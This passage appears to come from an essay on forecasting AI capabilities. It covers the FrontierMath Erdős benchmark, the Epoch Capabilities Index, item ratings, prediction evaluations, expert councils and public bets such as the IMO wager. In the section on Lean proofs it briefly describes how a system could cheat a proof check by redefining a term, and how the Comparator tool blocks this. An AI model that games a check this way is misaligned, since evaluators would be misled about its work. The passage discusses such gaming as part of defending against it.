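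Erdős posed Conjecture 1 in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought the numbers in such a set could never be packed much more tightly than the powers of two, but Astra showed that they can.

The attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official benchmark run. Every attempt at the two conjectures that Astra resolved in the official run succeeded, always for less than $300, so the official score probably wasn't luck. Larger budgets helped with a few others. But Epoch also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without success, so resolving many of those would probably take more than a few extra tries.

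A forecaster could have predicted any of several quantities here. The official score was 3 per cent, and the share resolved in any of Epoch's attempts was 7 per cent. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems, or 25 per cent, as solved by anyone. Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month, which don't count towards any model's score.

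Even the $300 limit needed interpreting. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time of the run, so Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At those prices, Astra had also disproved conjecture 1 within the limit. Epoch later recalculated the cost as $405 and excluded the result. A question on whether any model would score at least 4 per cent would have resolved "yes" before the correction and "no" after it.

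The published solutions will eventually end up in the training data of new models. Epoch therefore plans to drop every problem solved before a model's cutoff date and compare all models on the rest. This is a fair comparison, but the problems solved first are probably the easiest. Dropping the 17 solved so far would remove both of Astra's official successes and lower its score from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51. Anyone writing a forecasting question that stays open for years should therefore specify whether problems can be removed from the set.

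Nobody can solve an open problem by remembering its solution, but solving it may still take little generalisation. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small variation on known methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to recognise whether an idea is new. The problems also come from a few areas of mathematics. Seven are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, so a single insight might solve several. Success on these problems is good evidence that a model can do original mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar office job.

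### What people still check when a computer checks the proof

A mathematician who referees an ordinary proof has to follow the whole argument. In Lean, a program called the kernel checks the proof, and people only have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what it should. That statement may be only a few lines long even when the proof runs to thousands.

Epoch also uses a program called Comparator to stop systems from cheating. Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement that Epoch supplied, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes when the kernel rechecks it from scratch. This prevents a system from, for example, redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, and the isolated environment that Comparator runs in.

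Stating a problem correctly can be difficult. Erdős problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of numbers. In an earlier project, an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition of density and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. Of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from an existing library and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the team are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. Forecasters can, however, read the statements before they make a prediction.

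Requiring a formal proof also makes the test harder for reasons that have little to do with mathematical insight. An OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument and then use up its $300 budget trying to formalise it.

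Formal proofs are still about as good a way to resolve a forecast as forecasters are likely to get. Anyone who doubts a "yes" can run the checker on the published proof. A "no" is less certain, because it depends on Epoch having run the models properly, and repeating the run would cost thousands of dollars. The method also only works where people can write down exactly what counts as success, so it can't be used to judge an advert or a business plan.

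### Putting models and tests on one line

Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It places students and exams on the same line, so that a student's expected score depends on how far their ability lies above or below the difficulty of the exam. For AI models, a common version of the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

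where p is the expected score, C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50 per cent.

Suppose two tests have a slope of 0.1, and the first has a difficulty of 140. Model X takes only the first test and scores 73 per cent, which puts its capability at 150. Model Y takes only the second test and scores 50 per cent, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which we don't yet know. Model Z takes both. It scores 50 per cent on the first test, which puts its capability at 140, and 18 per cent on the second, so the second test's difficulty must be about 155. Y's capability is therefore about 155, roughly five points higher than X's, even though its raw score was 23 percentage points lower.

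The comparison between X and Y depends entirely on Z. If Z's developer had trained it on copies of the first test, and Z would otherwise have scored 38 per cent on that test, Z's true capability would be about 135 and the second test's difficulty about 150. X and Y would then be level. Contamination in one company's model can therefore change how two other companies' models compare.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to about 40 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, all capabilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated together, and the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The series can continue after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as some models have taken both the old tests and the harder ones that replace them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol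 with 162.

The same gain in ECI raises scores more on some tests than on others. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 150 should go from 49 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 48 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. The steeper test is better at separating models near its difficulty and worse at separating those far above or below it. A benchmark designer can cover a wider range by mixing easy and hard questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results there noisier.

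A resolver can use the ECI if the question names the date on which to read it. Epoch re-estimates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift even if its own results haven't changed, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The gap between two models can shift too, so a question about the gap has the same problem. Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, lie between 10 and 90 per cent. A model that came close to full marks on every test would therefore have no ECI until someone wrote harder ones. Costa adds that estimates from item response theory can be unstable when the models are few or very similar.

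### One general factor, or the tests people chose

Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test, which is supposed to measure a general ability behind many specific skills. The main argument for such a factor is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. There is also some evidence from outside the index, since a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch launched the ECI. If one factor explains most scores, forecasters could predict it and use the formula to work out a future model's score on each benchmark.

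But the factor may partly reflect which tests people chose to include. If 30 of 40 benchmarks were about mathematics and programming, a model could get a high overall value without being much good at anything else. Rankings differ even between those two subjects. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra has the highest value for mathematics, at 170, but Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra in software engineering, at 167 to 164. The factors researchers find also change with the models they study, and analyses of language models only months apart have produced different sets.

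Scores could also rise together because developers prepare for the same popular benchmarks. A company that spends more on training data for mathematics probably spends more on data for programming too. The two scores would then be correlated even if progress in one subject didn't improve the other.

People are also hard to place on a single scale with AI models, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and difficult for models, so no one order of difficulty suits both. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. This probably describes the differences better, but a question about which model is "more capable" then has no answer until someone chooses one axis or a way to combine all four.

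Researchers could test the general factor by estimating the ECI without one benchmark and then using it to predict models' scores on that benchmark. The best benchmark for this would be one written after the models' release. Accurate predictions would show that the factor extends beyond the tests used to calculate it. If the predictions were accurate for new mathematics tests but poor for, say, tests of event planning, forecasters would know roughly where to stop relying on the factor.

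### Rating what each item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what each test item requires, whereas item response theory infers difficulty from how models perform. They wrote 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of various fields, and features such as how unusual the item is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". For example, an item that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning with quantities.

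The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed on by five people. The researchers then tested 15 language models. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, using only items that are rated no higher on any other scale.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62 per cent of the relevant items correctly. If the test had included many more items at level 5, that percentage would have dropped below 40, but the ability would still have been 4.3. Adding new models to the comparison can change a model's ECI, but it wouldn't change the model's ability. So this method could solve the problem of a benchmark whose mix of easy and hard items changes between versions.

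Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which items each model would get right. They scored their predictor by the chance that it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictor averaged 0.84 on new items from tasks it had trained on, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of each question also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks.

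These results are encouraging, but the tasks were unfamiliar only to the predictor. The language models whose performance it predicted may have seen all 20 benchmarks in training. The predictor's accuracy also fell more on new benchmarks for reasoning models, which now lead most tests. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The best models already got a fair share of the level 5 items right, so testing today's models would require harder items.

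A question writer could use the scales to describe items that don't exist yet. For example, the question could be whether any model will solve half of a set of new puzzles rated 5 for abstraction and at most 2 on every other scale, with the puzzles written after forecasting closes. Forecasters would know roughly what to expect, and developers would have no particular items to prepare for. The writer would have to name the exact scales and the rater. If a company withdraws the model that does the rating, its replacement might rate the same puzzles differently, so the resolver should keep a set of items with agreed ratings to check the replacement against.

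### Recording more than the time a task takes

METR's time horizon describes each task by how long it takes a person. In 2026 some evaluation researchers proposed recording several features of a task instead, because they doubt that time explains most of a task's difficulty. For example, a two-hour task with a vague goal may be much harder for a model than a two-hour task with a clear goal. Tasks with clear goals are easier to collect, so a measure based only on time may overstate what models can do in ordinary work.

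The other features could include what a client would pay for the result, what the labour costs and how much help a person had to give the AI. Researchers could then check which features predict success among tasks that take the same time. Some plausible features will probably not predict it. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the fee for each job had little correlation with its difficulty.

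The proposal's preferred feature is the combined cost of human and AI labour. Suppose a programmer paid $80 an hour needs 10 hours to do a task without AI, or two hours with an AI model that costs $40 to run. The combined cost is $200. This is easier to measure than unaided human time, because programmers increasingly refuse to do long tasks without AI. It also accounts for teams and for differences in skill, since an expert's hour costs more than a beginner's.

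The combined cost falls as AI improves. If, a year later, the same task needs one hour of human work and $10 of computing, it costs $90, though it is as hard as before. The proposed solution is to keep separate sets of tasks with costs from different dates. A forecasting question would need to specify one of those sets, and the resolver would need records of what human work and computing cost at the time.

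Several features are also harder to forecast than one. Most people can imagine a two-hour task, but few can imagine a task defined by eight numbers or judge whether a sample of such tasks is representative. After reviewing 56 sources, Costa similarly concluded that none of the 16 kinds of measurement he identified for AI progress as a whole could replace the others. The simplest solution for a question writer is probably to ask about each feature separately, since a combined score would need weights that people could dispute.

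### Predicting a second test from a first

Someone who understands how a model generalises should be able to predict its results on a test they haven't run. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes measuring this understanding directly with a "prediction evaluation". For example, a developer sees a model's results on one set of tests and predicts its results on another. A judge then runs the second set and grades the predictions.

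Chan imagines a regulator using this before approving a risky model. The regulator writes new tests that cover the same kind of task with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer. The developer stays in a monitored environment where it can't run the tests, and predicts "yes" or "no" whether the model will succeed on each one. If the predictions are barely better than chance, the regulator might ask for more testing or delay the release.

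Chan gives 50 per cent accuracy as an example of chance, but that baseline can be far too low. If a model passes 90 of 100 tests, someone who predicts a pass every time is right 90 per cent of the time without understanding the model. Asking for probabilities allows a fairer comparison. Someone who knows only the pass rate and gives every test a 0.9 chance of a pass gets a Brier score of 0.09. A developer who scores 0.06 has removed a third of that error by knowing which tests the model is likely to fail. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

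A regulator would also have to watch for bias. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, but if the regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, the scoring rule will give developers a reason to predict more ability than they expect. Chan suggests judging the developer's reasoning as well as the answers, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

Prediction evaluations may also not be worth the effort. Developers who are unsure how a model will behave could run more tests on it instead. And if nobody can predict test results well, repeating these evaluations for every model would reveal little. Chan treats both as open questions. Prediction seems at least possible for written questions with definite answers, since Zhou and colleagues' predictor did much better than guessing, even on new benchmarks.

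The procedure suits forecasting well because the questions are precise and can resolve within days. However, it measures how predictable a model is rather than how well it generalises. A model that fails at every unfamiliar task is perfectly predictable, unlike one that succeeds at half of them in no obvious pattern. To learn about both, the judge should publish the model's success rate on the second set of tests alongside the predictors' Brier scores. The method also needs a model that already exists. To forecast systems in 2030, people could predict both figures for that year's evaluation, if somebody commits to running it.

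## Resolving forecasts by expert judgement, question sets and bets

A question writer can also keep a broad question, such as whether AI can learn most office jobs quickly, and change how people decide the answer. A panel of experts can rule on it, several narrower questions can stand in for it, or two people who disagree can bet on it under terms they both accept.

### A council that rules on what AI could do

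In 2019 the team Parallel Forecast set up an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, whose members needed technical training in AI, to rule on questions that public records can't settle. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello just by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered chess and Go that way by then, so the prediction was very probably right. But if nobody had built the Othello program, a strict resolver would have to rule "no". If the question includes a counterfactual clause, the council instead judges whether someone could have built the program if they had tried.

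Parallel Forecast's question about a school mathematics exam includes such a clause. It asked whether a neural network would score at least 70 per cent by 2021 on a set of problems that DeepMind had published in 2019. Any of three things would resolve it "yes":

- a credible report of such a score
- a council ruling that a competent lab could build such a system if it tried, with 95 per cent probability
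- a council ruling, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network's result on another benchmark was equally impressive.

When a council rules on what a lab could build, the outcome no longer depends on whether any lab cares about the exam, which addresses the problem of trivial pathways. When it rules on whether other results are equally impressive, the question can still be resolved if researchers move to another benchmark. A council can also decide what a term like "hardcoded knowledge" covers, and Parallel Forecast planned to publish the verdicts as precedents.

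The 95 per cent requirement creates a new problem, because a question can resolve "no" even when the ability exists. Suppose a well-calibrated council is 80 per cent sure that a lab could succeed on each of 20 such questions. The ability exists in about 16 cases, but all 20 questions resolve "no" unless somebody publishes a result. A forecaster who is confident about the technology but expects patchy evidence should therefore give a low probability. They are predicting how sure the judges will be and what the judges will find impressive, which may change as people get used to AI.

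Several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. The council was to have at least five members and decide by majority vote. If each member independently rules correctly 80 per cent of the time, a five-member council is right 94 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same briefing, the council is right only 80 per cent of the time. Members didn't have to explain their votes, so a forecaster who lost couldn't check their reasoning. Parallel Forecast recognised the danger that forecasters would predict the judges' opinions instead of the event, and advised choosing evaluators whose opinions are harder to predict than the event.

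A list of AI questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in about 2023 leaves many answers to a "resolution council". Its compilers wrote as though the council had yet to be created, and it isn't clear that it ever did much work. One question is how much less computation AI will need to match the records of April 2023 on a large collection of benchmarks. The council would estimate the average number of times the computation needed had halved. For example, a task that needed 64 units in April 2023 and 4 in 2030 would count as log₂(64/4) = 4 halvings. The compilers were less keen on asking a council how much risk of extinction a larger training run would carry, because its members might know no more about it than the forecasters.

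### Two judges of the same milestones

Judges can disagree even about narrow tasks. In 2016 the group AI Impacts asked AI experts when various tasks would become feasible for AI. In early 2023 an analyst decided which of the tasks AI had managed and scored the experts' median forecasts. The analyst counted ten tasks, where the experts had expected nine, and the forecasts received a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been 0.26 if all the forecast dates had been later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.29 if they had been sooner by the same factor.

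Another forecaster working through the same list disagreed about five tasks: transcribing speech, translating, playing the video game StarCraft, writing a school essay and explaining a computer's moves in a game. Three of these disagreements would have added a milestone to the total and two would have removed one, so the two forecasters' totals differed by only one. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that judges agree.

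The analyst then changed two of the disputed rulings. DeepMind's StarCraft program had outplayed 99.8 per cent of human players but not the champions, and the analyst decided that "the best human players" meant the champions. The analyst changed the ruling on explaining moves to "met", partly because ChatGPT had given a clear account of a game it was only asked to imagine watching. For translation, the analyst had relied on the opinions of three bilingual friends, though a better-funded panel could have run proper tests.

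The disputed school essay affected the results more than one milestone should. Under the original ruling, being too cautious appeared to hurt the score less than being too optimistic. If the analyst had counted the milestone as met, that difference would have disappeared, with the later and sooner versions tied at 0.29, and the experts' score would have worsened to 0.24.

For generalisation, the most revealing dispute was over a milestone that required a system to write a Python sorting program "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by the quicksort method. OpenAI's Codex could write such a program, but it had trained on public code that included quicksort. A researcher at AI Impacts thought this training broke the condition, while the analyst thought "given" referred only to what the system received after training. They agreed on the facts about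 Codex and disagreed about whether prior training counted, so more evidence about its abilities would not have settled the matter.

The survey had also told the experts to ignore whether labs would choose to attempt a task, but the analyst counted only what labs had achieved and announced. Angry Birds therefore counted as a failure, although the experts had given it a 90 per cent chance of being feasible by then and no major lab seems to have tried seriously. A council with a counterfactual clause might have ruled the other way, but only by estimating what a lab could have done.

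### Several questions instead of one

Forecasters can avoid some of these arguments by asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. *Future Indices*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed this method, and Sempere recommends it for imprecise ideas such as human-level AI. No single question has to capture the whole idea, so an odd result on one question distorts the index less.

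Suppose the idea is that AI can learn unfamiliar office work quickly by 2030. The questions and forecasts below are invented.

| | January forecast | June forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A system scores 80% on a named benchmark of unfamiliar games | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Ten employers agree that a system learnt a new clerical job in a week | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A fifth of surveyed firms use AI for tasks nobody set it up to do | 0.40 | 0.40 |
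| **Index with equal weights** | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| **Index with 60% of the weight on the employers** | 0.42 | 0.39 |

With equal weights, the index rose between January and June, but with most of the weight on the employers' verdict, it fell. The forecasters can't settle which index is right, because the choice of weights depends on what "learning office work" is taken to mean. The question writer can at least publish the weights before anyone forecasts, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result. The index is the share of the total weight that forecasters expect to resolve "yes", not the probability that AI "can learn office work".

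Combining questions helps only if they go wrong for different reasons. If each of three questions has an independent 20 per cent chance of giving a misleading answer, the chance that at least two of them mislead is about 10 per cent. If developers train their systems for all three, however, all three may mislead at once. Sempere adds that a set takes more work to write and resolve, that very similar questions are dull to forecast, and that some ideas, such as AI "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous however many questions people ask.

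A bet can use a set of events in the same way. The Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* is about a bet by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that no more than one event on a list would happen by 2026. The list included a score above 90 per cent on the MATH benchmark and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away about as fast as a person. Each counted as one event, although the robot would be much better evidence than the mathematics score that AI can handle unfamiliar kitchens.

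### Markets that resolve to someone's opinion

A question can also resolve to a probability. *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, another Manifold market, would resolve "yes" if an AI system did so before 2026. If nobody had shown this, and no negative result appeared in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to its author's probability that someone could have done it with an existing model. If that probability was 70 per cent, each "yes" share would pay 70 per cent of its full value.

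This avoids the cliff at 95 per cent, because a judge who is 80 per cent sure can resolve the question at 80. But it makes the price harder to read. Suppose traders see a 10 per cent chance of a successful demonstration, a 30 per cent chance of a negative result and a 60 per cent chance of neither, in which case they expect the author to say 70 per cent. The fair price is

0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52.

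The actual price was 51 per cent in December 2025. A reader couldn't tell from this price whether traders doubted AI's ability, expected a negative study or thought the author would be hard to convince.

The author tightened the fallback after trading had begun, by specifying four months of one engineer's time and average Brier scores over all of Metaculus's yes/no questions. The author had also promised not to trade, and later regretted it, but the promise is useful because an author who owned "yes" shares could make money by claiming a higher credence, and nobody else can check what the author really believes. For similar reasons, the creator of *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* won't bet on it. That market relies on "general consensus" because its creator thinks the way Marcus, a prominent AI critic, scored his own earlier predictions is debatable.

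Manifold has a market on whether the criteria for Metaculus's stricter AGI question are too weak, which its creator will resolve by opinion only after the Metaculus question resolves. If the creator is unsure, the market may resolve to the average view of a few AI safety researchers. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether the system has a fundamental limit that stops it from, say, running a company or developing medicines, or whether it only needs more computing power.

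In Dafoe's terms, this market estimates P(not E | Y), the chance that the important event has not happened if the criteria are met. A price of 76 per cent implies about a 24 per cent chance that the creator will accept the system as AGI. If the Metaculus question had a 60 per cent chance of resolving "yes" by 2035, the chance of it resolving "yes" with a system the creator accepted would be 0.6 × 0.24, or about 14 per cent. Only a handful of people have traded, so the figure is little more than an illustration. However, question writers could attach a market like this to any proxy.

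### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

To make a public bet, the two sides have to find an event that their theories predict differently. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study AI risk, had argued for years about whether AI progress would be smooth. In late 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six very hard problems. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Christiano gave AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem.

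Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by 0.16/0.08 = 2 to 1, or one bit. If it did not, the evidence would favour Christiano by 0.92/0.84, about 1.1 to 1. After a gold, a reader who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. One commenter thought that was far too large a change for a bet neither man had thought much about, and Christiano largely agreed.

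The terms of the bet needed clarifying, even with a criterion as specific as a gold medal. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant a system built before that July's contest. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market that would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged success, traders argued about whether a new model's results on the 2024 problems would count. One trader estimated the chance that Yudkowsky would claim victory based on his own wording. Christiano clarified at length that he required full solutions, at most four and a half hours for each day's problems, and no picking the best of a hundred attempts. If the grading was unclear, he would use his own probability that the answers deserved gold.

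In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that they had solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. IMO officials graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Christiano conceded, and the market resolved "yes" in December. Neither man had forecast the gold medal well, with Brier scores of 0.85 and 0.71.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, though by less if AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He had also warned that the bet mainly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Yudkowsky stressed that they had settled on the bet only after he had named several of Christiano's other expectations that he found less likely, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world. Those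 expectations were closer to the original argument but would take much longer to check.

People also disagree about what the medal shows about generality. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) considers the result a big deal because both companies used general language models without outside tools. However, Google had given its model a collection of worked solutions and some hints on IMO problems. The article also quotes Terence Tao's warning that results depend heavily on conditions, such as how much time a system gets and whether someone selects its best answer.

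Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the problems happened to be uninformative. On a difficulty scale devised by a US team coach, the five problems that AI solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 in another contest. Epoch AI thought the main advance was in reliability, because the systems wrote five complete proofs with only one submission each. Christiano lost the bet even though the problem that both systems failed was a very hard combinatorics problem, the kind he had doubted a language model could solve.

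### Gary Marcus's wagers

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his optimism about AGI, raising Marcus's earlier offer of $100,000. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted. Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, from December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

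- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists
- answer questions about a new novel
- write accurate biographies and obituaries
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write sound legal briefs
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

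The bet combines most of the methods above. It uses a set of equally weighted questions, and judges with broad discretion decide the outcome. Under its counterfactual clause, a task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. Ten separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, and the judges may decide how general the systems are.

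If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus risks $2,000. At those odds, a bettor in Brundage's position would need to be 91 per cent sure of winning to expect to break even. But both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so only the choice of charity depends on the result. The terms also include a request that readers not infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

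Marcus and Brundage agree that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but seven would be harder to interpret. A system that did everything except produce prize-worthy books, screenplays and discoveries would fall short of the bet's threshold, even though it could learn new games, write software and follow a novel. In Dafoe's terms, a "yes" would mean much more than a "no". The bet's terms have also changed already. After a mathematician and a computer scientist discussed the proof task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to proofs that build on existing computer libraries, and suggested 20 correct translations out of 20 as the standard.

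The bet is still open. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, claimed that by the end of 2025 the best system had managed at most four of the tasks, and perhaps none. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, agreed, though she thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Neither assessment covers 2026 models, and judges would now have to consider GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

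Taylor also lists a bet that needs almost no judging. Michael Druggan will win or lose $1,000 depending on whether the mathematician Daniel Litt says, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematics. Litt has a bet with Besiroglu about whether AI will write papers good enough for a top journal, so he has a stake in a question closely related to the one he will judge.

### What each method costs and protects

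Parallel Forecast expected each council member to spend five to nine hours on a batch of questions, or 25 to 45 hours in total for five members, whereas one person can state a credence in minutes. Language models may also make other kinds of judging faster. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers ten predictions about tasks such as playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old without special training. The forecaster scored them in August, largely by delegating the work to two AI models, which saved time but relied on AI to judge AI capabilities.

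| Method | Cost | Clarity beforehand | Resistance to gaming | Fidelity to the broad idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert council | High | Low, unless past rulings guide it | Hard to train for, but judges may have interests | High, if judges get good evidence |
| Question set | Medium to high | High, once the weights are public | Developers must hit several targets | Depends on the questions and weights |
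| Author's credence | Very low | Low | Poor if the author trades | Only as good as the author's judgement |
| Named bet | Hours of negotiation, sometimes months of judging | Varies, but each side has a reason to look for loopholes | Opponents watch each other | Limited to what the two sides can agree to test |

Developers can't optimise for the judges' verdict as directly as for a benchmark, though they can prepare a demonstration that impresses the judges. Forecasters would have less to guess if the judges ruled separately on a few dozen past cases and the rulings were published before the question opened. The rulings would show how often the judges disagree and on what kinds of case. If they disagreed about whether Codex had been "given" quicksort, for example, the question writer could still change the wording.
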